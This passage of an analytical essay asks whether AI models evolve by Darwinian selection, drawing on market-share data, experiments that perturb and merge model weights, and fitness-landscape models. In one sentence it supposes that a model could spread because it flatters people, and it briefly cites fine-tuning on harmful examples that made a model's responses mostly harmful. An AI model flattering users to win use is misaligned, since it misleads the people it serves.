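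Shared training data, methods and objectives tend to make models' behaviour converge. This is the strongest part of the claim in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that AI lacks heritable variation. Training many models to minimize the same error on the same problem pushes them all towards the same answers. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions and on a fixed problem, a model with enough data approaches the lowest error its design allows, after which random changes cannot be expected to help. Distillation adds to the convergence when many student models learn from the same few teacher models.

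Developers want models for different purposes, as Hendrycks pointed out, so the proof does not show that variation has run out among AI models in general. Specialization could even increase variation, for example if derivatives of a multilingual model each concentrated on a different language. On Hugging Face, though, most of these derivatives move towards the same language, and over 75% of the models that list any language list English.

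*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* proposes keeping a swarm of models and deliberately mutating them. Each coefficient in a model has a trained value plus a deviation that builds up through random mutations. Retraining updates the trained value but leaves the deviation in place. The mutations usually make a single model worse, but when the problem changes unpredictably, one of the mutants may happen to suit the new conditions. If each mutant independently had a 10% chance of doing so, a swarm of 10 would have a 65% chance of containing at least one suitable model, and a swarm of 20 would have an 88% chance.

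The experiment used artificial prediction problems in which each model had only four coefficients and the correct values changed every ten steps on average. The swarm combined the models' predictions, giving more weight to those that had recently been accurate. After about 80% of the changes, the best model came from the mutated swarm. The method worked best when mutation moved the models about as fast as the problem changed.

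This clearly demonstrates that variation can be valuable, but the swarm is a poor example of a Darwinian population because no model produces offspring. A successful model gains influence over the combined prediction and can lose it later, so the process is more like shifting money between investments. The paper calls the mutations heritable because they persist, but they persist only within the same model. The paper also acknowledges that the benefit of variation depends on the number of coefficients. Here there are only four, and with billions, a random mutation would be much less likely to land near the new best values.

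### Borrowing between lineages

Boudry and Friederich regard inheritance from a few parents in the previous generation as a feature of paradigm cases of natural selection. Such inheritance produces a tree whose branches stay separate. They contrast it with horizontal transmission and with oblique transmission, in which individuals acquire traits from elders other than their parents. They expect AI developers to share innovations so freely that the branches become tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

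AI developers can transfer traits between model families by distilling or merging models. They can also imitate a method without copying any weights, for example by using a training technique that another company has described. Laufer and colleagues found that merging is much rarer than other ways of making derivatives. They suggest that if it became common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become part of one connected family.

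Populations can evolve even when their lineages exchange traits. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, bacteria often acquire genes from unrelated bacteria and are still good examples of Darwinian evolution. An acquired gene usually arrives intact, and the recipient passes it on to its descendants. Traits that one AI model acquires from another can also persist, since anyone who copies a distilled model also copies what it learned from its teacher model.

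The speed of borrowing is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a new training method doubles a model family's number of derivatives each year, relative to its rivals. If the rivals take a year to adopt the method, the family will have twice as many derivatives as it would have had without the advantage. If they take a month, it will have only about 6% more. The method spreads either way, but when rivals adopt it quickly, the family that introduced it gains little, which leaves little difference between families for selection to act on. The methods themselves may form a better Darwinian population, as cultural items sometimes do.

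### Learning that offspring inherit

A derivative model begins with everything that earlier training stored in its parent's weights, whereas an animal's DNA does not pass on what the animal learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses a mathematical model to compare this kind of inheritance, which it calls Lamarckian, with natural selection alone.

In the model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which leads to reproduction in each generation. All individuals face the same conditions, so a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success. At the start, the first action's chance of success changes permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already chooses it 60% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time.

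Under natural selection alone, the population improves only as the rare lineage spreads. It gains about 8% on the others per generation, so it needs roughly 114 generations just to reach half the population. With inherited learning, the other individuals also improve, by closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation:

f_next = f + 0.1 × (0.6 − f)

Here f is how often they choose the first action. The growth a population loses by behaving wrongly is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so each generation cuts the loss to about 0.9² = 81% of its previous value. Reducing the loss to 1% of its initial level takes about 22 generations, compared with 145 under natural selection alone. If each individual also tries one random improvement per generation before learning, it takes 6.2 generations.

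The comparison somewhat favors the versions with learning, because they assume that learning moves in the right direction, while the Darwinian version has no mutation and relies on a very rare lineage. It still shows why inherited learning makes a population less Darwinian. As the other individuals learn, the rare lineage loses its advantage and selection weakens. With these numbers, learning is faster than selection in the long run if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

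Selection matters again when individuals learn toward the wrong target. Suppose a faulty test rewards them for choosing the first action 55% of the time instead of 60%. Those that learn will soon settle at 55%, and trying more variants will only get them there faster. The rare lineage still does slightly better because reproduction depends on the real conditions, not the test. But its advantage is now only about 0.5% per generation, and it would need well over 1,500 generations to reach half the population.

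## Whether AI systems spread because of their own traits

Faithful copying can preserve an improvement in an AI model, but selection can build on the improvement only if it affects which models people copy. S measures how much a model's success depends on its own traits, and α measures competition, or how much the spread of a better model leaves less room for worse ones.

A small example shows why S matters even if heredity is perfect. Suppose four models have quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every descendant has exactly the quality of its parent. If the models leave 1, 2, 3 and 4 descendants respectively, average quality rises from 2.5 to 3.0:

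(1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4) / 10 = 3.0

If they leave 4, 1, 1 and 4 descendants, the average stays where it was:

(4×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 + 4×4) / 10 = 2.5

With these numbers, the variance in descendants rises from 1.25 to 2.25. But the worst model has as many descendants as the best, so quality does not covary with the number of descendants, and the selection term of the Price equation is zero. A few models can therefore have far more descendants than the rest without average quality improving.

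S depends on why the models succeed, which the example leaves out. If a lottery decided which model left 1, 2, 3 or 4 descendants, the results would match the order of quality one time in 24. In that case, average quality would rise by 0.5 even though quality had no influence on the outcome. Descendant counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4, from worst model to best, could arise because some users want the cheapest model, which is also the worst, and everyone else wants the best. The models' own traits would then fully explain their success, and selection would favor both extremes over the middle. The variance in quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.85 while the average stayed the same. The example also has no new variants, and it assumes that quality is a single number on which all users agree.

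### What belongs to the model

If the individual is a set of weights, its intrinsic traits include what it can do, how it behaves, and how much computation it needs for each answer. Extrinsic influences include default placement on a phone, bundling with office software, a famous brand, a price that investors subsidize, a lucky release date, and network effects, which make a product more useful because other people already use it.

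One way to tell intrinsic from extrinsic differences in success is to imagine that someone secretly swaps two models' weights but leaves their names, prices and contracts unchanged. The difference in the models' success was mostly intrinsic if users switch names to keep the weights they prefer, and mostly extrinsic if they stay with the same name.

Price and speed fall in between. Anyone with enough chips can rent out a model whose weights are public, so customers can often choose among several hosts for the same model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied such choices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models. At the end of 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten hosts. In a broader comparison of open models with several hosts, about 14% of the offers were more than five times as fast as the slowest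 offer for the same model.

Price also affects where people run a given set of weights. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price for a model by 10%, use of the model through that host rises by slightly more than 10%. They caution that demand may also affect prices, and that their method cannot fully rule this out.

As with heredity, the answer depends on what one counts as the individual:

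| Reason for success | For a set of weights | For a product |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at programming | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Speed | Partly intrinsic: the host's chips matter too | Mostly intrinsic, if the product includes its hosting |
| Price | Partly intrinsic: a small model is cheaper to run | Partly intrinsic: investors may cover losses |
| Fit with a particular coding tool | Partly intrinsic: the tool's makers can adapt it to the model | Intrinsic, if the tool is part of the product |
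| Brand | Extrinsic | Extrinsic: it depends on what people believe |
| Default placement | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

### Does use follow quality?

The use of open models is concentrated in a few model families. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares requests for frequently used open models that companies host. The five most popular families received 87% of these requests, and DeepSeek's V3/R1 alone received 32%.

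Derivatives of derivatives also get few of the downloads on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that only 7% go to models at least two steps removed from an original model. But downloads are an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that bots and automated tests inflate the count, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers adds only one. The report still finds a strong correlation between downloads and the other available data on use.

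Concentration alone doesn't show how high S is, because the popular models might simply be the best. Changes in use when new models appear are better evidence. Demirer and colleagues found that a model typically held first place on OpenRouter for only a few months in 2025. The ten leading models at the end of their study had accounted for 20% of use four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. If use depended only on brands and habits, the leaders should have changed much less often.

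A model can become popular even when its maker is not named. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name Optimus Alpha before announcing it. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that two popular programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, used the model heavily during this period. Some of that use may have been curiosity, but OpenAI's brand cannot have been the main reason for it.

The models people use have also become more capable. asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later, journal version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that the median benchmark score of the models in use, weighted by the amount of text each model processed, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. This rise would be expected if capability helps models spread, but users could also have caused it just by replacing old models with typical new ones, since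 the median newly released model scored more than 0.4 by then.

Other findings suggest that benchmark scores explain only part of a model's success. Open models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet they consistently processed less than 30% of the tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark without its extended reasoning mode. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but Claude was still more popular in both programming tools. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or may have benefited from its brand or from tools designed around it.

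Retention also depends on when a user starts. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, tracked how long people kept using particular models. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later. The researchers think early users had tasks that no previous model could do, and then built their systems around the first one that could. This is plausible, but because both groups used the same model, the difference in retention must come from the users, their tasks or the alternatives available to them.

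Such loyalty has limits. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models processed roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories accounted for only 23% of its traffic. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but the fall is too large for the difficulty of switching to have kept most use where it was. However, switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, while people who use a chatbot directly may lose their conversation history and personal settings if they leave.

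The popularity of consumer AI products can diverge widely from their models' capability rankings. The research organization Epoch AI combines over 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but 17 other models had taken the lead by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 800 million in October 2025. Anthropic's models took first place on the index twice in 2024, but this evidently did not stop ChatGPT's growth.

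The comparison shows that a product can keep its users through many changes of leader, which would be unlikely if people always moved to the highest-scoring model. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's success has little to do with quality. OpenAI replaced the models inside ChatGPT several times, and some of these also led the index, so a user who ignored the rankings and stayed with ChatGPT would have had a model at or near the top for much of the period. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

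### Poor measures of quality

A weak link between benchmark scores and popularity may reflect bad benchmarks rather than low S. Demirer and colleagues note that benchmark design can be arbitrary, that many benchmarks no longer separate the best models well, and that models may have seen some of the questions during training. A one-point rise in score may also represent a different amount of improvement at 20 than at 60.

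Suppose a model's use rose linearly with its value to users and depended on nothing else, but benchmark scores correlated with that value at only 0.6. Scores would then also correlate with use at 0.6 and explain only 36% of the variation in it. An observer might wrongly attribute the other 64% to luck and marketing.

But defining the best model as the one that people use most would be circular. S would then always look high, because quality and success would be the same thing. Estimating S requires a measure of how much people like each option when they don't know what others have chosen.

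### An experiment with eight histories

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built such a measure for music. They created a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it for free.

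The website randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. A song's share of downloads in this group served as the measure of its quality. The website divided the other participants equally among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so they were eight runs of the same process.

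Salganik and colleagues did this twice. The first experiment had 7,149 participants, who each saw the songs in a random order on a grid. The second had 7,192 participants and listed the songs in a single column, where participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top. In both experiments, each world had about 700 participants.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds. If a song had 10% of downloads in one world and 4% in another, the difference was 6 percentage points. The average difference was larger than that between two random halves of the independent group, and this result was statistically significant in both experiments. Inequality and unpredictability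 were both greater in the second experiment, where songs were ordered by popularity.

The best songs still never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. On Godfrey-Smith's scale, S was neither high nor close to zero, because differences between songs limited how well each could do, but early accidents had a large effect within those limits. The median participant listened to only one song, so a song that few people tried had little chance to win anyone over.

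The effect can be much stronger when people rely entirely on popularity. Suppose two identical models start with one user each. If every newcomer tossed a coin to choose between them, each model would end up with close to half of the users. If newcomers instead chose a model with a probability equal to its current share of users, each model's final share would be equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so there would be a one in five chance that one of them ended up with more than 90%. Someone who saw only the final shares could not tell that the models were identical.

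Parts of the AI market resemble the second experiment. OpenRouter ranks models by use, and Demirer and colleagues describe this ranking as influential. Developers also often hear about a model because others already use it. Salganik and colleagues expected marketing and media attention to make social influence stronger in real markets than in their experiment.

However, a company that uses AI has more ways to correct a bad choice than a teenager who visits a music website once. It can run two models on the same thousand customer questions, count the mistakes, and switch models a month later. S is therefore likely to be higher where buyers test models on their own tasks, as many software developers do, than where people use the chatbot that came with their phone. No experiment has checked this by rerunning the history of AI.

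### Can a distribution deal be inherited?

Someone might object that extrinsic advantages needn't weaken selection, because a model's successors can inherit them. If a phone manufacturer makes a company's assistant the default, the company can put its next model in the same place, much as possums born on a safe hillside tend to stay there.

A deal that gives a model more descendants can spread by selection without helping better models spread. Suppose one model has a quality of 3 and another has a quality of 4. Each would leave as many descendants as its quality score, but a deal triples the weaker model's number. The weaker model then leaves nine descendants and the better one leaves four. Average quality falls from 3.5 to about 3.3, even though each descendant has the same quality as its parent. If the descendants also inherit the deal, 84% of the population will have it after another round,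 and average quality will have fallen further.

The company's negotiators may also improve their deals over time by copying contract terms that worked and dropping those that didn't. This selection could produce complex and effective business practices, which could belong to a population of firms or contracts. It would help explain the origin of those practices, but it would explain little about how the models acquired their abilities.

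A deal can improve a model's abilities indirectly by bringing in money for chips and researchers, though the improvements still depend on what the researchers do with the money. The deal also makes no difference when a company chooses between candidates for the default position, since it covers whichever one the company chooses. S can therefore be high among the candidates inside a company but low among different companies' released products.

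### Do traits that win distribution count as intrinsic?

A second objection is that models may be distributed more widely because of their own traits. For example, a phone manufacturer may prefer a model small enough to run without an internet connection. The model's placement on the phone seems extrinsic, but it results from the model's size, an intrinsic trait, just as a beaver's pond results partly from the beaver's disposition to build dams.

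This objection is right about some cases. Suppose the manufacturer has room for a 4-gigabyte file. A model with 3 billion one-byte weights fits and one with 8 billion doesn't, so size explains why only the smaller one can be chosen. But if six models fit and the manufacturer chooses the one whose developer pays the most, size doesn't explain why it chose that model over the other five. Whether distribution depends on intrinsic traits can therefore vary with which models one compares.

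The imagined swap of weights helps here too. If the manufacturer would notice the swap and cancel the deal, it was probably using the model because of the model's traits. If it would continue with any adequate model from the same developer, those traits were mostly not the reason. Without a test like this, one could trace almost any success to a trait that contributed to it, and S would be high for everything.

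High S indicates that selection can act on a trait, but it also doesn't mean that the trait is good for users. If a model spreads because it flatters people, its success depends on its own behaviour as much as if it spread because it was accurate.

### Does one model's spread hold back another's?

α depends on what models need in order to spread. Storing another copy of a weights file costs very little and takes almost nothing away from other models. Running the model requires chips, and making a derivative requires chips and a developer's time, all of which are scarce.

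If a cloud company has 1,000 suitable chips and all of them are busy, it can give another 100 to one model only by taking 100 from others. Competition for those chips is then as strong as it can be. If the company instead buys 100 more chips for that model, the others lose nothing. So α, the strength of competition, can be high over a day and much lower over a year in which the supply of chips grows.

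Fradkin looked for competition by checking which models lost users when a new one appeared. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, but he saw no obvious change for rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of the models he compared it with, yet use of those models did not visibly decline. He concluded that some releases take users from existing models while others enlarge the market. Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern for other Sonnet models and for xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

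These findings probably understate competition, because OpenRouter was growing fast. Its daily traffic rose from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. A model whose use stayed constant while traffic grew fivefold would have lost four fifths of its share. Without the new releases, its use might have grown with the market.

The clearest displacement was unusual because Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced an older model from the same company. This is closer to one generation succeeding another than to one lineage outcompeting others. When an annual plant is replaced by its own seedlings, this does not show that they do better than the seedlings of other plants. For selection between model families, it matters more how much one company's success reduces another's, and those measured effects are weaker.

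Competition is also partly local. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers tend to use models close to the highest benchmark scores, while people use much less capable models for translation and role-play. A better programming model may have little effect on how much people use a cheap translation model, just as possums on one hill have little effect on possums on another.

Within a single customer, though, α can be high. The share of firms on Microsoft's cloud service Azure that used several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their use to one.

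Selection can occur even while the losing variants are still growing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that the four US laboratories' share of OpenRouter traffic fell to 23% while their total use was still rising. Suppose a group of models had 60% of a market, and its use doubled while total use grew 5.2-fold. Its share would fall to 23%. Similarly, when bacteria have surplus food, a strain can lose share while its numbers grow.

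A shortage of computing power can limit the spread of even the best model. Fradkin notes that capacity constraints may stop any one provider from capturing the market. If the company with the best model runs out of chips, it has to turn customers away or limit their use, and some will go to a model they like less. That model then spreads because its owner had spare chips. This lowers α, because the leader can't take more users from its competitors, and S, because a company's supply of chips partly determines which models grow.

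## Whether small changes to AI systems have small effects

Selection can improve AI systems step by step only if C, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, is high enough, even if the systems spread because of their own traits. *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* defines a fitness landscape as a set of genotypes connected by mutations, each with a fitness value for the organism it produces. For AI, the genotype could be a set of weights, a training recipe or a piece of text such as a program.

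On a rugged landscape, gradual evolution can stall before reaching the best design. Suppose a system scores 100, changing either of two settings lowers the score to 90, and changing both raises it to 120. Developers who change one setting at a time and keep only improvements will stay at 100. As *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes* explains, changes that are harmful alone but beneficial together can create many local peaks, which are designs better than all their neighbours but not necessarily the best overall.

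### Kauffman's NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a model in which one can adjust how rugged the landscape is. A design has N parts, each of which is either 0 or 1. Each part makes a random contribution between 0 and 1, which depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. Fitness is the average contribution:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

If N is 10 and K is 0, changing one part affects only that part's contribution, so fitness changes by at most 0.1. Each part has a best state regardless of the others' states, so a population can reach the single peak by improving one part at a time.

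If K is N − 1, changing any part redraws all ten contributions, so a design's fitness reveals nothing about its neighbours' fitness. Each design has ten neighbours, and its chance of being the best of those eleven is 1/11. Since there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs, the expected number of local peaks is

2^N / (N + 1) = 1,024 / 11 ≈ 93

A population can get stuck well before it finds the best design. If a design is better than 95% of all designs and has ten neighbours whose quality is independent of its own, the chance that none of them is better is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

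Ruggedness also depends on what counts as one step. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* shows that inversions, mutations that reverse a whole stretch of a genome, can let populations reach higher peaks in the NK model. A larger change may improve a design that no single small change can. So anyone scoring C has to specify how new variants arise, and in AI they arise in very different ways.

### Random changes to weights

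The closest AI equivalent of blind mutation is adding random noise to a model's weights. Tiny changes to the individual weights can add up to a large overall change. Noise of typical size σ in each of d weights moves the model a distance of about σ√d, so noise of size 0.001 moves a model with 10,000 weights by about 0.1 and a model with a billion weights by about 32.

Large models nevertheless tolerate a lot of noise in their weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several models in random directions and tested the models' knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance from the original weights and then collapsed. They call the region of stable scores a basin, and found that larger models have larger basins.

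Small changes can also have large effects. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead of choosing one at random, a short move in that direction destroyed all the abilities they tested. Ordinary training can also move a model in a harmful direction. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

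Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, measured something close to C. They added noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B and recorded when this changed the model's preferred next token. They checked how many of these changes they could predict by assuming that the effect of the noise was proportional to its size.

| Noise added to each weight | Token changes predicted correctly |
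|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The landscape is smooth at short range, but a model's response to small noise poorly predicts its response to noise several times larger.

### Are there better models nearby?

Evolution by selection requires that models tolerate noise and that some variants be better than the original. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random variants of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Larger models had a larger share of variants that beat the original on a given task. Most of these variants improved at one task and became worse at others.

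Gan and Isola also turned this into a training method. They generate up to 5,000 random variants, keep the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combine their answers by vote. The results mostly matched or exceeded those of standard methods given the same amount of training computation, although the comparison somewhat favoured their method because the models from the standard methods usually answered alone. Some of the improvement came from correct formatting. In one test of school mathematics, the selected variants reached 86.7% accuracy. The original model had found the right answer but written it in the wrong format for 19.0% of the questions, and had got the answer wrong for 12.3%.

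Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but doubt that they come from expert models among the nearby weights. They left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. After the same selection and voting, accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they perturbed the weights. This shows that varied answers and a vote can produce much of the benefit, though it doesn't rule out useful variants in weight space.

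The benefit comes largely from a committee of models voting together, which matters for evolution because a committee of 50 models has no single set of weights that a descendant could inherit. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, voting raised OLMo's accuracy from 66.6% to 91.7%, but averaging the variants' weights into one model raised it only to 68.4%. Gan and Isola had more success with distillation, in which they trained a single small model on its committee's answers. This raised the model's accuracy from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the committee's 76.4%.

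Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, suggest why such small changes can be enough. They adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one fixed set of numbers to each layer's internal activity, using the same numbers for every question. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as with a standard adapter that had about 100 times as many adjustable values. They conclude that the original models already had the ability and that the added numbers only led them to use it.

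If so, smoothness around a trained model mostly helps selection bring out and specialize existing abilities, and pre-training would still account for much of how those abilities arose. In another test, Gröger and colleagues trained standard adapters and kept only the part of their effect that was the same for every input. This preserved 92% of the improvement for rules the models could already follow, but 74% for arbitrary codes that they could learn only during adaptation. A push that was the same for every input did as well as a standard adapter when it was trained directly on such a code, so a small change can also add some new information if the model already has the ability to use it.

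### Evolving billions of weights

Evolution strategies use many rounds of variation and testing. In each round, a program makes random variants of a model, scores them, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this method to whole models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 variants per round. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights improved from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, while the best of the gradient-based reinforcement learning methods reached 32.5%.

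The advantage may not be general. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights and got 75.1% with an evolution strategy and 74.5% with GRPO, a common form of gradient-based reinforcement learning. But the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far. Most of the extra distance was a random walk through directions that hardly affected the task. Hoy and colleagues predict its length as

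distance = α √(dT / N)

where α is the size of each update, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of variants per round. With their values of 0.00075, 4 billion, 100 and 30, this gives about 87, which is almost exactly what they measured. After four tasks and 400 rounds it gives 173, again matching the measurement.

Biologists would call this drift across a plateau, where a population can move a long way through genotypes of equal fitness while selection acts on only a few traits. But changes that are neutral for one task can affect performance on another. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolved model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also links the loss of earlier abilities to these large, widespread changes.

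O'Connor's objection to a single score for C applies well to AI models. Some small changes to a model's weights have almost no effect, others have modest effects, and a few have large ones, so an average would hide the differences that matter most.

### Merging models

The two methods had moved the weights in almost unrelated directions, but Hoy and colleagues found no drop in performance along the straight line between the resulting models. Mixtures of the two models often performed as well as either one, or better. Such connected regions make merging possible, because the average of two good models within one is usually also good.

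Averaging the weights of two models often fails when developers trained them separately from random weights. For example, a tiny network with two internal units can calculate x − y if the first unit reads x and has an output weight of +1, while the second reads y and has an output weight of −1. Another network can do the same calculation with the two units swapped. If the two networks are averaged, each unit reads half of x plus half of y and has an output weight of +½ − ½ = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor usually avoid this problem because their corresponding units still do similar jobs.

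Researchers also use evolutionary search to choose how to mix models. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), one such search combined a Japanese language model with a mathematics model, and the result performed well on Japanese mathematics problems, though neither parent did. *Model Merging* also reports that MERGE³, a method that needs less computation, was 10% to 20% more accurate than standard merging when it mixed a mathematics model with models for particular languages. Testing the candidates takes the most computation in these searches, because each one is a large model that must be run on many questions.

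The system in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) came closer to a Darwinian population. Its models compete for a limited reward on each test question, so a model gains more by solving questions that few others can. The system picks pairs with complementary strengths, merges them, and keeps an offspring if it beats the worst model in the population. Using both merging and random mutation, it evolved networks of 19,210 weights from scratch to recognize handwritten digits. When the researchers started with trained models, they left out mutation because they considered random mutations "not effective" in larger models, so merging could only recombine what the first models contained. The later work on random variants suggests that this view of mutation was too pessimistic for large pre-trained language models.

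### Architectures and training recipes

Some changes to a training recipe make almost no difference. When Gröger and colleagues increased one model's adapter from 1.2 million to 74 million adjustable values, the model's accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points. Other changes have gradual effects. In Gan and Isola's experiments on Countdown, accuracy rose steadily as they tried more random variants, provided they kept only a small share.

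A small error in some settings also ruins the result. Qiu and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning methods made little progress without precise values for the learning rate (the size of each training step) and one other setting. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that evolution strategies have a critical noise level. Each update approaches the one gradient descent would make when the noise is well below this level, and the updates diverge when it is above. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) constructed a mathematical example in which changing a whole-number setting from 2 to 1 makes the training method move away from the best solution instead of towards it.

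New architectures are harder to classify because they can look like jumps. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, appeared in 2017 and dropped recurrence, the step-by-step processing that earlier language models relied on. But researchers had already added its central mechanism, attention, to recurrent translation models in 2014, and it improved them. Recurrent models with attention were therefore a working design between the older networks and the Transformer. One example can't show how often such intermediate designs exist, and the researchers did not arrive at these designs by trying random changes.

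Rearranging the parts of finished models gives a more direct comparison of small and large steps. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), a Japanese model scored 91.2 on a test of common sense. A merge that mixed weights scored 89.1, while one that sent information through layers from different models scored 67.7. A merge that used both methods scored 88.2. A structural change can therefore lower performance by itself but work well alongside other changes, as on a rugged landscape.

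Training recipes also influence how smooth the landscape of weights is. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then randomly changed the weights to look for variants that continued a straight line well. Untrained networks had no good variants nearby, while networks trained on many kinds of curve had plenty. Networks trained only on straight lines were already too good for random changes to improve them. If developers favour recipes whose models are easy to adapt, selection among recipes could raise C for the models' descendants.

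### Code and prompts

Random changes to computer code usually break it. For example, a program might calculate an average with the expression "total/count". Ten of the expression's 11 characters are letters in variable names. Replacing any of those letters almost always produces an undefined name, so at least nine in ten random replacements stop the program from working. Replacing the slash with a plus sign leaves a program that runs but gives the wrong answer.

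A language model can propose much better changes than random edits because it has learned from working programs. It might add a check for the case where "count" is zero, which takes dozens of characters but affects only that case. It can also make changes that have to occur together. Renaming a variable that appears in 40 places doesn't change what a program does, but renaming one occurrence at a time would leave the program broken until the last one was renamed. A model can edit all 40 at once, so it can cross a fitness valley that would stop single random edits.

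The same code can therefore have low C under random edits and fairly high C under a language model's edits. The higher C makes code a better candidate for cumulative selection. But if most of the model's edits work, the programming knowledge encoded in the model explains more of the resulting design, and selection explains less. Evolutionary searches over prompts and agents often rely on edits proposed by language models.

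Random edits do less damage to prompts than to code. A model told to answer "politley" will probably be polite anyway. But deleting "not" from an instruction not to reveal customers' addresses reverses its meaning. A small edit can also have a large effect because of the surrounding software. Gan and Isola note that a system that requires answers in JSON, a strict data format, may fail entirely if the model replies in ordinary sentences. Deleting "in JSON" from the prompt could therefore make a product useless even if the model's answers are still correct.

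### From training loss to survival in use

Height on a training-loss landscape measures how badly a model does at its training objective, such as predicting the next token, while height on a fitness landscape measures how many copies or descendants the model is expected to have. A gradual change in training loss can come with a sudden change in fitness, or no change at all.

Whether a small change appears to have a small effect depends partly on how researchers score answers. Chen and colleagues found smooth changes when they measured the probabilities that models assigned to text, but plateaus with sharp edges when they marked each generated answer right or wrong. Long tasks can exaggerate small improvements further. If an agent must complete 50 steps without a mistake, it finishes 36% of its tasks when it gets each step right 98% of the time, and 61% when it gets each step right 99% of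 the time. A company that requires a success rate of at least half would reject the less accurate agent and might use the more accurate one for all such tasks.

How buyers choose matters as well. If two models have quality q_A and q_B, a simple model of choice gives A's share of users as

share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(q_A − q_B)))

where β is how strongly buyers respond to quality. Suppose A is one point better. If β is 0.1, it gets about 52% of users, and if β is 5, it gets over 99%. The same improvement can therefore have a small or an enormous effect on adoption. It also matters where the rival stands, so a model's fitness can fall when another company releases something better, even though its own weights and training loss have not changed.

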